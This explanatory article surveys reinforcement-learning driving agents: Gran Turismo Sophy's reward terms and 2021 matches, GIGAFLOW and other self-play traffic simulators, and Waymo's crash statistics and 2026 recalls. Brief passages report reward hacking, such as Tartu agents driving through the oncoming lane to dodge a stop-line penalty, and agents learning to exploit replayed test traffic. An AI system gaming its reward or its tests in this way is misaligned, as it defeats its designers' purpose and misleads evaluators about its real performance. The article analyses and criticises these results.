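In July 2021 three top players tried to beat its lap times, each on a different track:

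| Track | Player | Player's best lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

On Seaside and Sarthe, all of Sophy's 100 test laps were faster than the best lap by any of thousands of players. The results on Maggiore were closer, and Gallo, who had practised against a replay of Sophy's lap, later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than the match-winning lap.

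Sophy reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while professional athletes need about 200 to 250. To check whether faster reactions explained its speed, Wurman and colleagues retrained it on Maggiore with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and its lap times were still superhuman. Human players had some advantages too, since they could change gear and adjust the traction control.

### Writing fair racing as a reward

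Sophy's reward is a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost against each car between 20 m behind and 40 m ahead |
| Off course | Time with at least three tyres out of bounds, multiplied by the speed or its square |
| Walls | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
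| Tyre slip | Sliding in a direction the tyres do not point (not used on Sarthe) |
| Any collision | A fixed penalty for contact, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | The square of the difference in speed when Sophy hits a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed penalty for contact that is probably Sophy's fault (Sarthe only) |

With the progress term alone, an agent behind a fast rival learns to follow it, because following earns plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The passing term gives the agent a reason to overtake. It also takes reward away when a rival gains ground, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly letting a car through and passing it again.

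Collisions were harder to handle. Racing accepts a little accidental contact, and human stewards consider the context before deciding who deserves a penalty. Sophy receives a signal from the game when two cars touch, but the signal doesn't identify who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to program rules for assigning blame, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team therefore penalised every collision, regardless of fault. On Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, raising this penalty made the agent very timid, so the team added the unsporting-collision term instead.

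A later agent's reward weights illustrate this trade-off. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), the agent earns 3 points for each metre it gains on a rival. For any contact, it loses 6 points plus half the square of the difference in speed. Going from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead therefore earns 3 × 20 = 60 points, while a brief touch at a speed difference of 2 metres per second loses 6 + 0.5 × 2² = 8 points.

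A pass that succeeds but carries a 30% risk of such a touch is worth 60 − 0.3 × 8 = 57.6 points on average, so the agent should try it. If the penalty were 300 points, the pass would be worth 60 − 0.3 × 300 = −30 points, and the agent should stay behind. The fixed penalty is the same whether the agent made a reckless move or the other driver swerved into it.

Even with the off-course term, the first version of Sophy chose routes that were too aggressive because it could keep the car stable on the simulated grass, according to *Residual-MPPI* (2024).

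People do not fully agree on what fair racing looks like. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents and picked the one that better fitted the instruction to win while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". They agreed with one another 79% of the time.

In the same study, a language model turned that instruction into reward functions for one car on one track. A second model compared the trained agents, and a researcher commented on the best one after each round. All ten final agents kept their contact and off-course time within limits based on Sophy's own results, and three finished higher than Sophy on average. When a language model gave the comments instead of the researcher, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. Contact time is a crude measure of sportsmanship because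 it doesn't reflect who caused the contact.

### Opponents that brake early

Self-play could not teach Sophy to race people safely. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent trained only against copies of itself may be unprepared for this, and will then hit the car in front and receive a penalty. In Go or chess, by contrast, a player is never punished for an opponent's mistake.

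Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of older agents and the built-in drivers.

Some skills also require practice in situations that seldom arise by chance. A car can gain speed on a straight by driving in the slipstream, the disturbed air behind another car, and then pull out to pass. But if the car in front always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The team, advised by a retired competitive player, set up important situations on each track and used simple programs to steer the rival cars along chosen lines. Sophy also practised from moments just before it had lost control. KataGo's developers similarly started some training games from ring positions.

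The final choice of agent depended on human judgement. A committee reviewed test results and videos, and test drivers then raced the best candidates.

### The two matches of 2021

In each match, four Sophy cars raced four top Japanese players once on each track. The eight finishers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for their teams, with double points on Sarthe. On 2 July the human players won 86 to 70.

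The researchers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mixture of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. They changed all of this between the matches, so the results do not show which change helped most. On 21 October Sophy won by 104 points to 52. These are points, not races, since the match had only three races:

| Track | Sophy's finishing places | Sophy's points | People's points |
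|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Maggiore | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Sarthe | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50 | 28 |

Sarthe had the most incidents. Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact there, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. One Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first bends, fell to last place and still won. Sophy's developers had found the crowded start so difficult that they used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres.

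Once a Sophy car had a small lead, the human drivers could not catch it, but its tactics were weaker than its driving. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back. It also tried to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when it could have waited.

### From three cars to 340

The version of Sophy that won in 2021 had one car for each of three tracks. Its reward weights and some of the reward terms differed between tracks, so it was not a general driver. The first public release, for Gran Turismo 7 in early 2023, covered four car-and-track pairings. In November 2023 Sony AI (2023) announced version 2.0, which drove more than 340 cars on nine tracks.

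The announcement does not state whether the new version uses one policy or many. If every car could race on every track, there would be at least 340 × 9 = 3,060 pairings. Ma and colleagues report that a production-level Sophy takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. At that rate, training a separate policy for every pairing would take about 84 years on one such set-up, or about four months on 250 of them. It is therefore more likely that each policy drives many cars, though there could still be one per track or per type of car. Luo and colleagues call the later version 2.1 a "specialist-policy deployment", but only to distinguish it from a general language agent, so the term does not show how many policies there are.

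One policy can learn to drive hundreds of cars. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) sorted about 500 cars by how unusual their weight, size, power source and other features were. They trained on the more ordinary 80% and tested on the rest, with separate training for each of three tracks.

The SPARC method trains two policies together. The first receives the car's features as input. The second receives only the last 50 observations and actions, and learns to infer from them the first policy's internal representation of the car. Only the second policy drives in the tests. The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars with which each kind of policy completed a lap.

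| Track | SPARC | Policy without any history | Policy told the car's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Nürburgring | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Giving an agent the car's features did not reliably help it drive unusual cars, perhaps because those features were unlike any in training. SPARC also performed best after an update changed the game's physics, completing a lap with more than 95% of the unfamiliar cars.

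This transfer is much better than that of the Atari agents, but the driving isn't superhuman. Grooten and colleagues compared SPARC's lap times with those of the game's built-in driver, which follows a preset line. Counting only the unfamiliar cars that finished a lap, SPARC was about 3% slower than this driver at Grand Valley, 1% slower on the Nürburgring and 4% faster at Catalunya.

### An opponent for ordinary players

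Most players have little fun against an opponent that always wins. After the 2021 match, Sony AI (2022) reported training Sophy to mimic human driving more closely, including its technique, steering and avoidance of penalties. The first public release had beginner, intermediate and expert levels. Part of the difficulty adjustment came from the cars. Players had a faster car than Sophy except in one-on-one races, where the cars were equal, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023).

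The stated aim of version 2.0 was an opponent whose sportsmanship and temperament would make races "enjoyable and challenging for all". Version 2.1, released in March 2025, lets players set up their own races, choose Sophy's cars, and set tyre wear and fuel use (Sony AI, 2025). The game's website lists 19 supported tracks (Gran Turismo, 2025). Version 3.0 arrived in a paid add-on in December 2025 and is the only computer opponent in the add-on's 50 new races.

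The evidence that players enjoy these versions comes mostly from the companies. Sony AI reports strong support from players and quotes champions, including Takuma Miyazono, who found racing Sophy "almost like driving against another human being". In its review *Gran Turismo 7*, the player site DG-Edge wrote that version 3.0 added a new dimension to solo play, but one review is not enough to tell how players of different abilities respond. The published experiments tested research versions of the agent and mainly measured speed and contact. A better test would have beginners and experts race against both Sophy and the older built-in drivers without knowing which was which, as researchers have done with partners in Hanabi and Overcooked.

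### Driving from a camera image

A real car does not know its rivals' exact positions. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that takes as input the view from the front of the car, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the car's speed, acceleration and recent steering. During training, a second network that evaluated the agent's actions also received the track map, but the agent did not need the map to drive.

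The agent drove 500 test laps alone on each of three tracks. More than 130,000 players had set times with each combination of car and track. The agent beat the fastest of them on 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa. It was about as fast as a version of Sophy that used the map.

Lee and colleagues then added opponents. Their agent also has a memory, which helps it keep track of cars it can no longer see. Without this memory, it could not overtake anyone. The agent started last in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. Mikail Hizal, a Gran Turismo champion, drove the same races separately rather than against the agent.

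In Tokyo the agent finished with a larger lead than either Hizal or Sophy. At Spa it beat Hizal and matched Sophy. At Sarthe it beat most of Hizal's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than Hizal or Sophy did. Lee and colleagues blame the unpredictable first corner, where most collisions happened, and suggest that knowing other cars' exact positions helped Sophy there.

The comparison with Hizal is limited. Hizal had three attempts per track and could restart after a spin, while each trained version of the agent drove 500 races. The researchers selected versions for testing partly by requiring less contact than in Hizal's worst result, yet the agent still had more contact overall than Hizal on Sarthe. Their plots show only the middle half of the results, so the worst collisions do not appear.

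Lee and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced the agent's actions. Near other cars, these were mostly the lower parts of the cars and their shadows, and on straights they were features such as treelines and the skyline. Professional drivers look at similar things, but maps of the Pong agents also looked reasonable even though those agents relied on a shortcut. Moving the treeline or removing the shadows would be a better test of how the agent uses them. Each agent trained with one type of car on one track in fixed weather, so these results do not show whether its skill would transfer.

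## Self-play driving in simulation and the use of human data

Sophy's designers wrote racing etiquette into its reward. Ordinary traffic has more rules than a race, and it depends on drivers giving way to each other. Self-play has still produced agents that drive very long distances in simulated traffic without crashing. Researchers disagree about how much human data, if any, such agents need to drive well among people.

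### GIGAFLOW's traffic of copies

GIGAFLOW is a driving simulator from Apple that fills a town with up to 150 road users. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one policy that controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent receives the lane map, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but not their destinations. Training used no recorded human driving. The agents covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors, for less than $5 per million km, or $8,000 in total.

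The reward has nine terms, and most of their weights vary at random from one driver to the next:

| Term | What the driver gains or loses | Variation between drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 point for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | Loses the weight plus 0.1 × speed in m/s | Weight 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Loses the weight | Weight 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Loses the weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk it exceeds | Weight 0 to 0.1 |
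| Lane | Small penalties for facing against the lane or leaving its centre | Weights vary 30-fold to 100-fold |
| Forward motion | Small gain for moving along the lane above 2.5 m/s | None |
| Reversing | Small penalty | Weight varies 30-fold |
| Stop line | Loses the weight for crossing on red | Weight 0 to 1 |
| Time | Tiny penalty while moving | None |

A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for hitting another car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is no more than it gains for reaching one waypoint. With a weight of 3, it loses 4 points. The traffic therefore includes both reckless and careful drivers. No agent can observe another's weights, so each has to be prepared for either kind. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, they can make the same policy drive cautiously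 or aggressively by choosing the weights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call the approach manual reward engineering, a label they also apply to a 2026 study of simulated highway traffic by Qiu and colleagues. The handling of traffic lights supports the second description. An agent that values early reward more than late reward has less incentive to wait at a long red light, so the designers kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less.

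### Three million kilometres between incidents

In the test behind GIGAFLOW's best-known result, the trained agent drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco.

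The human figures come from much harder conditions. All 50 drivers in each simulated world were copies of the same agent, with their weights set for safety. Each agent knew the exact positions of the cars around it, and the researchers made every vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side as a safety margin. They also removed the random disturbances used in training and replaced the randomised traffic lights with ordinary ones. The result shows that careful copies can avoid each other for a very long time. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published in the same month, reported that the leading reinforcement learning agents of the time fell far short of the human crash record.

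GIGAFLOW also beat specialised programs on three outside benchmarks without further training. In the two benchmarks built from real recordings, nuPlan and Waymax, the surrounding cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead, although the paper's abstract describes the tests as taking place "amidst human drivers". In Waymax the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and blamed the agent for five. Most of the others came from IDM cars swerving into it or from scenarios that began with the vehicles already touching.

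### The attempt in Tartu

In August 2026 a team at the University of Tartu in Estonia published an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results, as a step towards a real car in that city. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu with a similar randomised reward. They tried two kinds of network, a pooling network similar to GIGAFLOW's and a transformer. Both scored far below GIGAFLOW on CARLA, a driving simulator whose score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions:

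| CARLA test | Pooling network | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Tartu team worked at a much smaller scale than GIGAFLOW, so its results do not show that GIGAFLOW's are irreproducible. Its networks were about a tenth of the size. The pooling network trained on 630 simulated years of driving and the transformer on 57, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. GIGAFLOW had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, whereas the Tartu agents had never driven on any of them. The study is more useful for its account of what went wrong, since the team watched recordings of the failures. The table's counts for red lights and stop signs are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages the study reports.

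| What the agent did | Number | What the training reward asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line before the light turned red, but was still entering the junction when it did | 92 of 110 red-light violations | Nothing more, since the car was past the line |
| Drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane | 18 of 110 | Not to touch a red stop line |
| Did not stop at a stop sign, with nobody to give way to | 73 of 117 stop-sign violations | Nothing |
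| Stopped for another car, but before or after the sign | 28 of 117 | To avoid a collision |
| Did not stop, and created a dangerous situation | 16 of 117 | To avoid a collision |

Most of the red-light violations arose because CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light changes, while the Tartu simulator penalises only contact with a red line. The 18 cases in the oncoming lane, about 16% of the total, are reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. The Tartu simulator drew each stop line across the entering lane only, so the agent correctly learned that it could avoid the penalty by passing the light in the oncoming lane.

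The reward had no term for stop signs. Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and most are give-way signs, so the team did not want its agents to stop unless another car was coming. Only the 16 dangerous cases involved behaviour that the reward discouraged. Those cases, and the routes on which the agent took a wrong turn or stopped halfway round a tight bend, are better evidence that it learned badly. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights or stop signs. Sisask and colleagues found its paper inconsistent about whether GIGAFLOW penalised drivers for ignoring stop signs, so they can't say whether the reward explains the difference.

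### Who gives way

Some of the Tartu agent's behaviour followed a convention that people do not share. The team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car approaching a stop line on a side road would collide unless at least one changed speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one case. Copies of the agent evidently settled who should go first by some other means, which a human driver would not know.

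The agent treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already walking, it drove in front of 15% of them and usually passed behind the rest. It had no specific reward for giving way to pedestrians.

Randomising the weights produced varied drivers, but one driver's caution made little difference when the other was careless. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver.

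Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, which would close the loophole. They could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded, so they suggest learning to give way from human data.

### A small amount of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues take that approach in a method they call spiced self-play. The agent receives 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Human data provides the rest of the training signal, in two stages.

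The first step is to train an anchor by behavioural cloning on nine-second recordings of Waymo vehicles driven by expert humans, so 200 recordings make up 30 minutes of data. The anchor learns to predict the driver's next small movement forwards, sideways and in heading. It drives poorly on its own, and with 30 minutes of data it finished only 37% of test scenarios without an incident.

They then freeze the anchor and train the driving policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, to minimise this loss:

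L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, and L(θ) is the quantity that training lowers.
- L_PPO is the ordinary loss of the PPO algorithm. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, trains the network's estimate of future reward, and keeps some randomness in its choices.
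- o is what the agent observes at one moment.
- π_θ(·|o) is the list of probabilities the policy gives to every possible action, and τ(·|o) is the anchor's list for the same observation.
- D_KL is the distance between the lists. It is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the Diplomacy agents' penalty, but with the anchor's and the policy's probabilities swapped.
- E is an average over the situations that the policy itself drives into, including ones that no human recording contains.
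- λ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues use 0.075.

Suppose the anchor waits at some junction 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that waits 60% of the time is at a distance of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09 from the anchor. For a policy that waits only 10% of the time, the distance is about 1.36 and the penalty is 0.075 × 1.36 ≈ 0.10. The Diplomacy agents' penalty weighted the logarithms by the policy's own probabilities, which mainly penalises moves that people never make. Weighting by the anchor's probabilities mainly penalises dropping something people often do, such as waiting.

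Without the anchor, the sparse reward encourages speeding. Training multiplies a future reward by 0.99 for every 0.1-second step, so reaching the destination is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps, the average duration without the anchor, and 0.53 points after 64 steps, the average with it. If a crash subtracts 1 point and forfeits the destination reward, driving at the faster pace gives a higher expected reward even if it raises the risk of crashing by about 9 percentage points.

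### Results in replayed traffic

In the main test, the agent drove one car in 10,000 new scenarios from Waymo's recordings while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards it. The agent was compared with SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings, or about seven months if every car in them is counted separately.

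| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more made no clear difference to the collision rate. But the agent left the road more than twice as often as it did without human data, so the share of trips without any incident barely changed. Crossing a kerb is usually less serious than hitting a car, so using human data may still be worthwhile. SMART's low figure in the last column mostly reflects trips that ended short of the destination.

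The remaining crashes were milder with three hours of human data. The share of at-fault collisions in which the agent's speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% (about 50 crashes) to 2.0% (about one). The study reports a mean speed change of 2.10 m/s for the agent without human data, but its breakdown by speed implies a mean of at least 2.5 m/s, so one of these figures must be wrong.

The advantage over imitation shrinks in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenarios where the recorded paths crossed most often, the agents trained with 30 minutes and 3 hours of human data had at-fault collision rates of 2.6% and 2.8%, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for the self-play agent trained without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents keep the same lead over both SMART and self-play without human data in these scenarios, but the rates support this only for the latter.

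The "30 minutes" figure also leaves out some of the human data the agent used. Self-play drew on up to 50,000 recorded scenarios, each of which supplied the road layout and every road user's starting point and final position, which became its destination. With only ten such scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. Cornelisse and colleagues call this information metadata and note that it is much cheaper to collect than good driving demonstrations, but agents can still learn from it where real road users tend to go.

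### What a replayed driver cannot do

Replayed traffic preserves the speeds and gaps of real drivers, but the recorded cars cannot react to the agent. If the agent pulls out in front of a recorded car, that car drives into it, even though a person would have slowed down. Replay can therefore make an assertive agent look worse than it would be among people. The rule for fault can make the agent look better than it is, because a collision in which a recorded car hits the agent from behind does not count against the agent, even if the agent cut in too closely.

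An agent can also learn to exploit replay. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against recorded traffic. When tested in replay, these agents had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3%, lower than those of any self-play agent. Their rates rose to between 0.8 and 1.2% when every car was a copy of the agent. They had learned to drive among cars that never respond, which is also how the other cars behave in the replay test.

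As a second test, the team replaced the recordings with IDM cars. In the difficult scenarios the at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with three hours. The three-hour result is no clear improvement over using no human data. No person drove the other cars in either test, so the study shows that the agent fits recorded human behaviour better, but it is only indirect evidence about live drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues list this among its limitations.

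### A large model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much stronger model of human driving. Its reference model, CAT-K, has about 3.2 million parameters and learned from Waymo's recordings. CAT-K receives the whole scene, while the driving policy receives only its surroundings and has about 65,000 parameters. At every step the reference gives a probability for each possible movement of each car, so an agent can learn which of its own actions were unlike a person's. The loss penalises distance from the reference, this time weighted by the policy's probabilities, as in Diplomacy. The agent is also rewarded for choosing movements to which the reference gives a high probability, but Chang and colleagues found that most of the effect comes from the distance penalty.

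SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for CAT-K. In the challenge, a program generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of traffic, and the score measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions are among them. SPACeR collided less often than CAT-K and ran about ten times as fast.

The quality of the reference model mattered little. A version with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.636 on its own, but the policy anchored to it still reached 0.732. This fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that their realism score stopped improving after 30 minutes of data, although SPACeR varied the size of the reference model rather than the amount of driving it was trained on. Cornelisse and colleagues also object that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main training runs followed recordings,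 so the anchor was not the only human influence.

Similarity to a recording is also an imperfect standard. In one of SPACeR's test scenes, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the agent carried on along the road, and the agent got a low score even though its choice was legal. Sensor errors in some recordings make cars appear to collide, and agents that reproduce those collisions score higher.

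### More varied worlds instead of human data

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, uses no human driving in training. It places road users at random on real road maps from Waymo's and nuPlan's data and in five synthetic towns. Besides copies of the agent, the streets contain scripted cars, parked vehicles, crash sites, roadworks and people crossing away from crosswalks. Vehicle sizes, handling and reward weights vary as in GIGAFLOW, and the reward terms closely follow GIGAFLOW's.

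A self-play agent can keep to the correct side of the road without human examples because the map marks each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving against it. TerraZero's agents drove on the left in Singapore for the same reason. The map does not specify who goes first when either of two drivers could go, or how much distance drivers should keep.

On nuPlan's standard test, TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100, slightly ahead of GIGAFLOW's 93.8. A replay of the human driver's recorded path scored 82.05, presumably because it could not adjust to the surrounding IDM cars, which moved differently from the original traffic. Scoring higher than the replay is therefore weak evidence that an agent drives better than a person.

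TerraZero's lead was larger on InterPlan, where it scored 70.87 against 63.66 for the best earlier program. InterPlan rewrites recorded scenes into rare situations such as roadworks and accident sites, which real robotaxis have also handled badly. Wu and colleagues credit the scripted hazards in training, which closely resemble the test's categories. The result shows that practice with known hazards works, but it is weaker evidence of how the program would handle hazards its designers did not think of.

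Wu and colleagues also repeated SPACeR's realism test, with these results:

| Method | Human driving behind it | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Start positions and destinations | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| SPACeR | Reference model trained on recordings | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
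| CAT-K | Direct imitation of recordings | 0.766 | – | 6% |

Without any human data, TerraZero matched SPACeR on vehicles but not on pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements may depend more on habits that no reward term describes. TerraZero's agent for this test also used more hardware, training on 32 data-centre processors, whereas SPACeR trained on one for a day or two. Spiced self-play needs 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

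All these systems receive clean lists of objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera images and reports that the learned driving skills carry over to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the vision system. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues warn that researchers cannot make claims about physical driving until they have transferred such policies to real cars.

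### What would settle the disagreement

The published scores are not enough to rank these methods. Cornelisse and colleagues report a realism score of 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, below TerraZero's 0.740, but their plain self-play agent scored 0.680 while SPACeR's scored 0.710, so the two set-ups are not equivalent. Nobody has published results for TerraZero on the at-fault test in replayed traffic, or for spiced self-play on InterPlan.

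The disagreement is over whether human data adds anything once the training world is varied enough. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it adds little for vehicles, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues found a large gain over self-play in a world with few variations and a sparse reward. An experiment could train four agents with the same network and computing budget, one for each combination of training with or without TerraZero's varied worlds and with or without a 30-minute anchor of human data. If the anchor helps only the agents trained without the varied worlds, variety can replace it.

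People should drive some of the other cars in the test traffic, for instance in linked driving simulators. Besides crashes, the researchers should record how often the agent forces a person to brake hard and who goes first at junctions like Tartu's. There, a policy that relies on the car on the main road giving way would meet a human driver who does not.

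## Waymo's cars at closed lanes, school buses and police signals

GIGAFLOW's drivers met other road users only in simulation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars among real drivers, roadworks and police officers. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But since December 2025 the company has issued recalls because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, passed school buses that were letting children on or off, and failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic.

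In a recall, a manufacturer notifies the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by sending them new software.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo uses the crash rate of human drivers in the areas it serves to estimate how many crashes people would have had over the distance its cars drove. It then compares that estimate with the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

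Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is 82% of the human total, people would have had about 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer, which leaves only about three. Two more would have cut the reduction to about 91%, so this figure is less certain than the one for all injuries.

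The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, which people seldom do, so the IIHS kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of 736 reports on automated vehicles met this standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

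Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Deciding which reports to keep is a matter of judgement, but even if the researchers had wrongly dropped one Waymo crash for every one they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than that of human drivers.

The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure, although IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. Waymo's rate for all the crashes in the study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo drove too few miles there for a firm conclusion.

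Both comparisons use the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk, so Waymo is superhuman only in the looser sense of beating a typical person. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that many people drive old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The roads also differ, and crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

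Neither comparison helps much in judging Waymo on freeways. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. An older version of Waymo's safety page describes its human benchmark as covering surface streets, which exclude freeways.

The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that companies can use such totals as public relations and to play down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

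### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone on the freeway. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help its cars notice and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride that month, said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

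Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 of its cars able to use freeways without a driver. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the entries to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

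A car that does not recognise a closure needs better detection, while one that recognises the closure but ranks it below another danger, such as a vehicle stopped ahead, needs different priorities. Sophy's designers had a similar problem with priorities when they weighed the penalty for a collision against the value of a pass. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closures, but it does not state how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each fault.

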